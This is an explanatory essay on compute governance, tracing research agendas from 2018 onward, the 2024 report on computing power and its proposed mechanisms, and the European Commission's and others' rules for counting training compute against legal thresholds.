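# Compute Governance: Research Agendas and Their Open Problems

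## Compute and the research agendas that proposed governing it

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centres it runs on. In this field, "compute" means both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The idea is appealing mostly because AI depends on physical equipment. The machines that train a leading AI model fill large buildings and draw as much power as a town, while anyone can copy software or a dataset and send it abroad in minutes. From about 2018, a fairly small group of researchers began asking whether governments could use this difference to oversee AI, and they published much of their thinking as lists of unanswered questions.

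### Chips, clusters and providers

An AI chip is a high-end processor built for data centres and for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The dominant kind developed from the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, a job that splits into many small calculations, so they gave the chips many cores that work at the same time. Neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern AI, can be split up in the same way. Gaming cards also came from these early GPUs, but the term "AI chip" does not cover them.

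One chip is far too slow to train a large model. A cluster connects hundreds or many thousands of chips through a fast network so that they can share a job, and a data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools them. A compute provider rents out this capacity, usually as a cloud service. The biggest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A developer can therefore train a model without owning any chips, and may be in a different country from the company that owns the hardware.

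The supply chain for AI chips starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the type needed for the most advanced chips. Nvidia and most of its rivals design chips but own no factories, so they pay foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) puts the cost of a single advanced plant at up to $20 billion, which helps explain why there are so few. By its figures, TSMC had 59 per cent of the foundry market in 2016, compared with 11 per cent for the runner-up, and Nvidia had about 73 per cent of the GPU market in late 2017. Other firms package the chips with memory and build them into servers for the cloud companies and AI developers that run the data centres.

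### An amount and a speed

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point, and a total in FLOP measures how much computation took place. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster computes. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. A petaflop/s-day sounds like a speed but is an amount of computation. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

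*Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) gives about 3.64 × 10²³ FLOP for the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A cluster of 1,000 chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, close to the datasheet figure for Nvidia's A100 chip of the same year, would have a combined peak of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that speed, the training would take 1.2 million seconds, or two weeks. In practice it takes longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same amount of computation would take five weeks.

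A figure for a chip's speed also means little without the number format, because chips handle short formats (16 bits, say) faster than long ones (32 bits). Some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, so totals for the same computation can differ by a factor of two. Heim did not think this mattered much for studying trends, since training compute was then doubling about every six months, but it matters more for a law that sets a threshold at a specific number.

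Models consume compute in three stages: pre-training, later training and inference. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text or images through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that material well. In later training, they adjust the model further, using selected examples or rewarding good answers, so that it follows instructions or solves problems. Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer users. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so each token takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, roughly a trillionth of what the training took. But a popular model produces so many tokens that inference can consume more compute over the model's lifetime than training did.

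### The first proposals, 2018

In this field, a research agenda lists questions its author would like other people to answer, with reasons for asking them and pointers to existing work. Some agendas try to cover a whole field over dozens of pages, while others are annotated lists for students who need a project. They contain few results, but they are useful as sources because they record what informed people thought they did not know at a given date and, less deliberately, what those people thought needed no argument.

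Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, wrote an analysis rather than an agenda, but the later agendas start from the position it reached. He complained that most writing on the social effects of AI treated computing power as a mere trigger for progress. A 2016 White House report, for instance, named more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress and said little more about them. Hwang asked how chip design, the supply chain and the methods of AI research shape who controls the technology and who benefits from it.

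Hwang distinguished training, which needs large machines in a few places, from inference, which can move onto specialised chips inside a car or a phone. Developers can't correct a faulty model on those chips as easily as they could in the cloud, and Hwang thought this might push regulators to place duties on those who create models, before release. He also noted that compute can substitute for data. A program that learns a game by playing against itself needs more computation but no records of human games, and a robot that practises in a simulation similarly replaces data with computation. These methods favour companies that already own a lot of hardware.

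From there Hwang concluded that hardware is more centralised than software or data, "more able to be monitored", and harder to move out of a regulator's reach. The market shares support the claim about centralisation well. The claim about monitoring needs more evidence, because knowing who the few manufacturers are does not show where a chip goes after the sale or what its buyer does with it. Hwang warned that techniques that let models learn from a handful of examples, or carry knowledge from one task to another, might reduce the need for compute, and that dependence on scarce hardware would itself give researchers a motive to find them. He still thought compute would likely remain a key ingredient, given what people then understood about machine learning, but he wanted any policy to allow for the chance that new research would overturn that assumption.

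*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), published in August 2018 by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is a full research agenda. It divides research on the governance of AI into three clusters, covering the technical landscape, the politics between firms and states, and the institutions one would ideally want. It concentrates on extreme risks, and Dafoe is frank about its limits, comparing reading it to a firehose. Compute does not appear in any of its nine main headings. Dafoe treats it as one of several inputs to progress and mainly considers how it could make progress sudden.

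One route is a hardware overhang, meaning a large stock of existing computing power that a new algorithm suddenly makes useful. Another arises because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Once a developer has trained a system, Dafoe pointed out, the same machines could run thousands of copies of it. The GPT-3 figures support this. A cluster that sustains 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as in the example above, could in principle generate some 340,000 tokens per second, enough for 34,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. Real systems use their chips less fully when they generate text, so the true number would be lower, but it could be much lower and still be in the thousands. Anyone who wants to limit what an AI developer can do therefore has to consider how the cluster is used after training as well as during it.

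Dafoe also listed verification among the ways to avoid or end a race between states, under a heading about third-party standards and enforcement. The agenda separately discusses both parts of compute governance, an input that one might measure and agreements that somebody would have to check.

### Questions for a regulator, 2021

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collects project ideas from people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mostly for junior researchers, with the caution that each idea represents only its writer's view. Anderljung wrote the section on compute, most of which is about what to do next. He argues briefly that powerful systems will probably need massive amounts of compute, especially if the scaling hypothesis holds (the view that models keep improving as developers train them with more compute), and that compute is easier to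 detect than talent, ideas or data because it takes up space, uses energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

The mildest proposal is the compute fund, through which a government gives academics or safety researchers access to computing power. Anderljung asked why the government should not simply give them money. Buying compute in bulk is cheaper, and universities may obstruct researchers who want to spend millions on machines. But academics seek citations, and hiring another postdoc may earn them more citations than a large training run would. If so, free compute alone will not make university groups a check on the corporate laboratories, the role many supporters of such funds hoped they would play.

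His second idea has lasted longer. It treats compute providers, including chip companies as well as cloud companies, as a "node" of governance, meaning a point where rules can be applied. This raises the questions of what a provider could monitor or forbid, at what cost, and whether it should have to establish who its customers are, as banks do. Anderljung relayed a scheme from unpublished work by Shahar Avin, a researcher on AI risk, in which duties grow with the amount of compute an actor can use. Large users would report what they do with it, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks. Anderljung also noted that monitoring intrudes on customers' privacy and that a strict provider may lose customers to a lax one. For example, after Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in early 2021, Parler was back online with another host in about a month.

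Another choice is whether to target cloud companies or hardware companies first. Cloud companies see more of what their customers do, but the heaviest users of compute often own their machines, so only hardware companies deal with them. Anderljung left the choice open and said that providers would be little help either way if small amounts of compute are enough to cause great harm, if computation is spread over many untraceable machines, or if the danger comes from a government that makes its own chips.

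Anderljung's discussion of China's access to chips mostly summarised the work of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, which argued that China could not make cutting-edge chips and that the United States and its allies should preserve and use this bottleneck. Anderljung wanted them to use it sparingly. He thought most of its value lay in mutual dependence and in being able to see where chips went, and that heavy use would drive China to build its own chip industry. The United States adopted broad export controls the following year.

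Heim, an electrical engineer by training, wrote his series in the same months, drawing on about 300 hours of work. He repeated the physical case for governing compute and cited Anderljung and Carlier for it, so the two documents are not independent arguments. He also adopted the goal of restricting less cautious actors' access to compute from people he had talked to. He reported that they agreed on this goal, and that they agreed more about compute than about other parts of AI governance. Heim did not present this agreement as more than the opinion of a small circle.

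Heim added most in his appendix of questions, which he insisted was "not a research agenda or anything close to it". He asked which measure of hardware performance is the most informative, given that datasheets list peak speeds that nobody reaches. He also asked how much of the growth in training compute comes from better chips and how much from bigger budgets, which matters because budgets are limited. Forecasters often assumed that growth would stop once spending reached one per cent of GDP, but if better chips account for more of the trend than people think, it can continue for longer. Other questions were how fast the links between data centres would have to be for one training run to span several of them, and whether anyone could switch off hardware remotely. Developers rarely published how much compute a model had taken, so researchers had to build their own datasets before they could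 study compute use.

### From importance to verification

In 2018 the open question was how computing power affects the course of AI. By 2021 researchers took its importance for granted and asked how to monitor its use. Avin's scheme, for example, cannot work unless somebody can count the compute a project uses, somebody has a duty to report the count, and somebody else can check whether the report is true. The 2021 lists include all three problems but don't solve them. A long 2024 report, which GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* summarises, addressed them along with the question of when such oversight would do more harm than good.

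Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, a later list of possible projects, point out that training costs only recently rose beyond what fairly large firms could afford, and that there were few leading laboratories even before that. Something other than compute must have been holding other firms back. A footnote in Dafoe suggests treating progress as the minimum of several inputs, so that only the scarcest one limits it. If compute is at 3 and good ideas are at 1, a rule that cuts compute to 2 has no effect on progress, but if compute starts at 1, any cut reduces progress immediately.

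The formula is crude because inputs can partly replace one another. Hwang's self-playing programs, for example, replace data with compute. The observation about laboratories covers years when a leading training run was still cheap, so compute may since have become the scarcest input. But Barnard and Robertson expect the bottleneck to move again, perhaps to algorithms or money, and ask for a systematic survey of the alternatives.

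## The 2024 report on computing power: its argument and its open questions

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument that the 2021 lists had mostly taken for granted. Of its nineteen authors, five worked at OpenAI and four at GovAI, and most of the others were at universities, including Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto and Montreal. Anderljung and Avin both took part, so the report develops the earlier group's thinking more than it tests it from outside. According to the first page, being an author does not imply agreement with every claim, and the report does not represent the views of anyone's employer. The nineteen also disagree considerably about which of the policies they describe, if any, would be desirable, so a policy's inclusion is weak evidence that any particular author recommends it.

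### The argument and the objections to it

The argument starts from the claim that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, need a great deal of compute. An authority can detect large amounts of compute, exclude people from using them and quantify them, and only a few companies can make the chips. The report concludes that compute is the easiest input to govern. This is a comparison with data, algorithms and talent, and it could be true even if compute were fairly hard to govern, so long as the rest were harder. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that results, as follows:

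| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and each "high" in the first column has a real objection to answer.

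The report's evidence that compute matters is mostly historical. The training compute of notable systems grew by a factor of about 350 million in thirteen years. Over the same period, the number of operations per dollar doubled every two to two and a half years, growing by a factor of roughly 40 to 90 in total. Bigger budgets must account for the remaining factor of several million, and developers would hardly have spent so much if more compute had not improved their systems. The report also cites scaling laws, which describe the observed tendency of a model's error to fall smoothly as compute, data and parameters increase.

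But better methods let developers reach any given capability with fewer operations each year, and better chips make those operations cheaper. Sastry and colleagues concede that AI becomes "somewhat less governable" as a result, but reply that the first developer to reach a new level of capability will still need the most compute. Regulators can therefore oversee the few firms at the frontier for as long as more compute keeps producing better models. This seems right about frontier models, but it doesn't cover small specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Sastry and colleagues say that regulators would need other tools if a model of that size were dangerous. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that extra compute at the time of use might lift a model trained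 below a legal threshold to the level of models above it, a possibility that the 2024 report mentions only in a footnote.

Large computing clusters can be detected because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But a satellite image of a building doesn't show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. The report acknowledges this and says owners would have to monitor their machines and report how customers use them, which raises the privacy problems that detecting buildings from outside seemed to avoid.

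Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Published algorithms lack this property, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. A trained model is also a file that can be copied. Once somebody steals or publishes its weights (the stored parameters), other people can run it on relatively little hardware, and control of the original cluster no longer helps. Sastry and colleagues argue that because copies are so hard to find afterwards, regulators should act during development, while the work still needs a large cluster. They add that even small-scale use of a model might do disproportionate harm, for example by designing a pathogen. This is a good argument for acting early, but it also makes the scheme depend on how well developers guard their weights.

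The report is too confident about quantifiability when it says that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Counting chips and reading their datasheets is easy, but the amount of computation that went into a particular model is a different quantity, and a footnote notes that the methods for measuring it are not fully standardised. The report's appendix also lists verification as an open problem. The claim holds for hardware in a known place with a cooperative owner, but regulators are most worried about other cases.

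The report's argument also relies on the supply chain being concentrated. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Nvidia later had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Critics of export controls share Anderljung's worry about driving China to make its own chips, and they cite the advanced chip that Huawei put in its phones in 2023. The report responds that a wholly separate supply chain would be extremely hard to build, but could happen in time. Recent evidence supports the report. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that China made between 1 and 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and forecasts 1 to 2 per cent for 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) forecasts that the American lead in AI supercomputers will last at least another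 six years.

### Three capacities and twelve mechanisms

Sastry and colleagues think compute can help governments know who develops and uses advanced AI (visibility), influence who gets compute and for what (allocation), and prevent or respond to rule violations (enforcement). They illustrate each with four mechanisms and call all of their descriptions brief and exploratory, though some mechanisms are much closer to practice than others.

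The first mechanism for visibility is public information, such as company announcements and satellite images, from which anyone can estimate roughly who owns large clusters. The second is compulsory reporting by cloud providers and developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required such reports for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The third is an international chip registry, in which manufacturers would give each AI chip an identifier and sellers would record every transfer. How to attach the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip was an open question. The fourth is privacy-preserving workload monitoring, which would let a regulator see what kind of job a cluster is running without seeing the data or the code.

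The mildest way to allocate compute is through a more selective compute fund that favours beneficial projects. It would especially favour defensive ones, such as AI for cybersecurity, so that defences are built before the threats they counter spread. Governments could also redistribute compute between countries or within them. Export controls do this by denying chips to a rival. Governments could instead reserve some existing capacity for the Global South at subsidised prices, because new data centres there would take years to build.

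Changing the overall pace of AI is far more drastic. A quota on chip production would raise prices and discourage investment in factories, so the report also considers a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them at a chosen rate. In one example, the reserve's managers meet every six months, decide that progress is too fast, and fill only half of each order. Manufacturers would still have a reason to expand, but the stored chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, and the managers would have a power over a whole technical field that societies rarely give anyone. The last allocation mechanism is a joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Rivals could raise their contributions step by step, and the more each one contributed, the less likely it would be to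 have a hidden project of similar size.

The report gives its strongest warning about enforcement through technology, which it calls "highly speculative". One idea is to limit the speed at which chips can communicate outside a small authorised group, so that nobody can join thousands of them into a training cluster. Another is to give each chip a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. Under multiparty control, chips would start a large job only once several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The fourth mechanism needs no new chips, which makes it a slightly odd fit with the others. Cloud companies can already cut customers off, so the law could require them to make large amounts of compute conditional on, say, an audit of the customer's model. The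 report discusses the dangers of these mechanisms at some length, chiefly loss of privacy and concentration of power, and proposes guardrails against them.

### The comparison with uranium

An appendix compares AI chips with uranium. Miners extract ore, mills turn it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants produce fuel for reactors or, with more enrichment, for bombs. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training uses chips and data to produce a model that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both have a stage at which inspectors can count something. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making them have only one manufacturer, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

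The analogy also extends to "breakout time", which for nuclear inspectors is the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar figure can be calculated for a cluster. At the speed and utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume elsewhere (990 trillion operations per second for each H100, and 30 per cent), 20,000 chips would need about 195 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A breakout time for AI would need regular revision, because the number of operations behind a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb stays much the same from one decade to the next.

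Other differences matter more in practice. Chips emit no radiation, so detectors at ports can't find them, and inspectors lose the chemical and radioactive traces that nuclear accounting relies on. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like ore, because it does the processing and can be reused. The most serious difference is that model weights contain the result of the expensive step, which is training. Knowing how a bomb works does not give anyone the material to build one, and this has helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But someone with moderate skill who obtains model weights can skip the training, and controls on chips cannot undo the leak. The report concludes from this that protections should be in place before dangerous weights become widely available, whereas the nuclear system grew piecemeal in response to crises.

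### Eight research directions

The report ends with eight areas for further research. The first is the effects of greater compute efficiency. If a capability eventually spreads to poorer actors, compute policy only determines when they get it. This leaves the questions of how society should use the extra time and whether the spreading systems will favour attackers or defenders. A second area is trustworthy verification. An inspector who counts the chips in a building may also see other secrets, and the report asks how severe this trade-off is and what could ease it. The area on security and privacy raises almost the same questions for compute governance in general. On responsible compute provision, the report asks which good practices by cloud companies the law should require, which it could encourage by making providers partly liable for lax checks, and which the industry would adopt on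 its own.

The other four directions are regulatory flight, countries caught in geopolitical competition, the limits of scaling, and pilot studies. Work from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to all of them.

### Regulatory flight

Regulatory flight is the movement of an activity to a place with lighter rules. Sastry and colleagues asked which compute policies it would undermine most and how to make it less likely. They were concerned about both manufacturers who build supply chains without American parts and customers who choose the provider least able to monitor them.

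Distance does little to stop companies from moving computing work elsewhere. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models what would happen if companies built data centres where energy is plentiful and sent the work there. Halving the permitted delay in answering users, from 100 to 50 milliseconds, led to only about a 3 per cent increase in the share of data-centre capacity still held up. Training should be even easier to move because no user is waiting for a reply. However, the law can prevent some work from moving. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) points out that banks, hospitals and government bodies often face rules on where their data may go, which exclude many otherwise attractive sites.

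Whether companies would want to leave is a separate question. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that delays in getting the site running cost more than any other factor they tested. A year's delay to an American site costs about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million. The model doesn't include AI regulation, but its results suggest which rules would drive companies away. A reporting duty that costs a few million dollars would barely change the site's value, while a licence that delayed construction by a year would move the United States from second place to fifth among the ten countries.

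*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It finds that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly where regulation and tax incentives favour them, while Google and Meta expand where renewable energy and good network connections are available. "Regulation" here need not mean rules about AI, so the finding shows that some firms respond to local law, but not that they would respond to compute governance.

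A company that moves its work abroad may still be subject to its home regulator, because states can claim authority over their own companies' conduct abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. If 54 per cent of the world's capacity is on American soil, American law could reach 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing power, many projects were only plans, and 36 per cent of the value had no identified operator. If American firms ran all the projects with no identified operator, the total would be 93 per cent, but the data on Chinese projects are also thin, so the American share may be overstated. A legal claim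 also does not guarantee control, since the host country has a claim too. Still, for the United States at least, the figures are a reason to attach duties to the operator as well as to the site.

### Countries caught in geopolitical competition

The 2024 report asked how other countries would respond to the rivalry between great powers, whether they would have to ally with one of them, and how this would affect chip supply chains. Richardson and colleagues could confirm a domestic operator for only 11 per cent of the investment value in their data, although many governments had promoted local data centres as a route to independence. Every AI project for which they could identify the chips used American designs. They found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia), so countries may already have largely sorted into camps through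 ordinary contracts.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting is still useful to a government because it can tax, inspect and bargain with a company that has already invested in its territory. Even a single-digit share of world capacity, they argue, could give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Few countries are in a position to try. By their figures, the United States hosted about three-quarters of advanced AI computing in 2025, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. The United Arab Emirates is the main exception, and it came first in their financial model, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States. That ranking doesn't account for the recent war between the United States and Iran. With a year's delay, higher construction costs and higher insurance premiums, the Emirates drop to sixth.

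Countries without large clusters depend on access to other people's models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how export controls cut businesses off from certain frontier models. Using the models through big cloud platforms did not protect these businesses, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. The paper predicts that suppliers' governments will ask for concessions in return for continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) compares how two countries cope with dependence. South Korea, which depends on both the United States and China, delays and hedges, while Singapore works with each of them on particular tasks and avoids commitments it could not reverse. Singapore's case suggests that a country need not pick a side, though it is one small and unusually well-connected state.

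### Limits of scaling

If developers could no longer increase the compute used for each new model, those behind would catch up, and there would no longer be a small group at the frontier to regulate. Sastry and colleagues therefore asked what practical and fundamental limits there are on this growth. If the trends of the time continued, one leading training run would cost about 2.2 per cent of US GDP in 2032, close to the yearly cost of the Apollo programme. They thought no one would pay this unless the returns were immense.

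Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 2026 spending on compute clusters by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of GDP. The projection was for a single training run in 2032, whereas this money pays for many clusters that will run for years and serve customers as well as train models. But the figure makes it harder to argue that nobody would ever invest on that scale.

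Electricity is the other obvious limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need 1 to 5 gigawatts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 4 to 16. Both editions judge that power will probably not prevent growth from continuing at current rates before 2030. The 2026 edition bases this on efforts that could support runs of about 10 gigawatts, which would not be enough if the need were near the top of its range. It finds a wider margin for chips, since production could allow 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 by 2030 and current growth needs only 10,000 times.

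*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews an analysis of a training run of that size, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and finds the run technically feasible by 2030. It considers limits on power and chips, as well as a "latency wall", which arises because some steps in training must wait for others however many chips share the work. It also notes that technical feasibility does not show that developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Up to 2030, then, money seems a tighter limit than physics. The 2030s are much less certain, because budgets cannot keep multiplying once they are a noticeable share of a national economy.

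### Pilot studies

Most of the twelve mechanisms were still only proposals in 2024, and the report recommended small trials before anyone relied on them. Its model was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites and showed that seismic instruments could measure them. The report also cited an earlier proposal for a trial of compute measurement.

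Researchers have since produced more detailed designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on arms control practice to set out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts hardware mechanisms by feasibility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need to trust each chip. According to the paper, the method yields raw evidence of compute use, which somebody would still have to analyse to check whether the operator had described the work correctly and followed the rules. These are all steps that come before a pilot. The 1988 experiment settled a question because two governments that distrusted each other took the measurements themselves, on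 real explosions. The equivalent here would be for rival parties to test a method on a working cluster.

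## Compute accounting: what counts as training compute

Any joint test of that kind needs an agreed quantity to measure, and training compute is less well defined than it sounds. Two engineers with full access to the same training run can get different totals because they use different methods or disagree about which work belonged to the run. Since 2024, an industry consortium, a group of outside experts and the European Commission have each proposed rules for counting it. The Commission's rules matter most because a developer takes on extra legal duties in the European Union once a general-purpose model's total passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

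### Counting from the design and counting from the machines

A parameter-based estimate starts from the model's design. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes the same two operations per parameter per token as inference. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

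C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting a token each time it is processed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a model that processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which grows with the length of the text. The omission usually matters little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The Commission tries to rule out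 cases with a large gap by requiring that a model have far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. But for an input of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is only about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The Commission probably meant to refer to the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters.

A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

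C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP/s and their utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model's developer reported 370,000 H100 chip-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 30 per cent that Sastry and colleagues assume, it would be about 4 × 10²³. Developers can log their real utilisation, but outsiders have to guess. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20 to 60 per cent, so an estimate based only on the chips and hours is uncertain by a factor of three.

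### From operations to dollars

Hardware-based compute estimates are easy to convert into money. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues add a price of $5.60 per chip-hour to their figures for the H100 (990 trillion FLOP/s at 30 per cent utilisation). At that rate, one chip performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs 18.7 million chip-hours and costs about $105 million, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 93.5 million and costs about $520 million. Their statement that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs no less than $100 million is therefore true, but it is a very loose lower bound, since the run would cost about $260 million even at 60 per cent utilisation.

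Erben and colleagues cite the same report for a cost of $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the footnote's rates give $52 million. They thought a law could use cost instead of compute, but that this would be harder. Regulators would have to decide whether to count salaries and experiments, and keep adjusting the figure as computation gets cheaper. At the rate of price decline Erben and colleagues use, a fixed sum would pay for a run about 4.5 times as large after five years.

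### Where the two estimates disagree

For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both and that regulators use a mean of the two. The body of the study uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the two figures differ. For a model with estimates of 7.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10²⁴, so only the geometric mean would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

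Number precision mostly causes errors in the hardware-based estimate. Chips typically run twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so anyone who uses the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run gets half the true total. A separate question is whether an 8-bit operation should count for less than a 16-bit one. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that all operations count equally, because a model's capabilities depend mainly on how many there are. The Commission has adopted the same rule.

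Erben and colleagues also use the factor of six, but they make an odd exception for experimental models that store each parameter in a single bit. They suggest that the factor could fall to 0.16 for these models because the operations use about a 38th of the energy. This would reduce the count for a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²³, even though using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations.

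A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so P should count only the parameters used for each token. For a model that has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens, the correct total is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 2.4 × 10²⁵. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models. The hardware-based estimate avoids this mistake because inactive parameters take up no computing time.

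Estimating training compute from records of how busy the chips were can give too high a total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and compute them again when needed. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission don't count this recomputation because it doesn't make the model more capable. The chip records include it, so developers who use them have to subtract it.

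### A model close to the threshold

Disagreements about what to include can matter more than any of this. By the formula, training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below 10²⁵.

Now suppose another model, with 400 billion parameters, generated 5 trillion of those tokens. Text that a model generates for use in training is called synthetic data. Generating it takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so the 5 trillion tokens required 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including this brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

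The European Commission would count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data were not publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would not, because other developers could train on the same text, which makes it more like an ordinary dataset than a part of this model's training. They admit that the AI Act supports the opposite view, since its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) name synthetic data generation as part of the total. The Forum has no rule on this.

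The Commission also counts the compute used to generate text that the developer then discarded. If the larger model wrote ten tokens for every one that the developer kept, generating the text took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the total rises to 4.6 × 10²⁵. But if the developer had taken the same 5 trillion tokens from a public collection, only the compute used to train on them would count. The Commission makes this exception because nobody may be able to tell such text from the rest of the public data. This is sensible for enforcement, but it means that two identical models can have totals that differ by a factor of seven.

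The example also shows that regulators can expect little precision near the threshold. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a model whose true total is 1.03 × 10²⁵, any figure from about 7.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ would be within that margin.

### What each set of rules includes

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The Forum mainly lists what to exclude.

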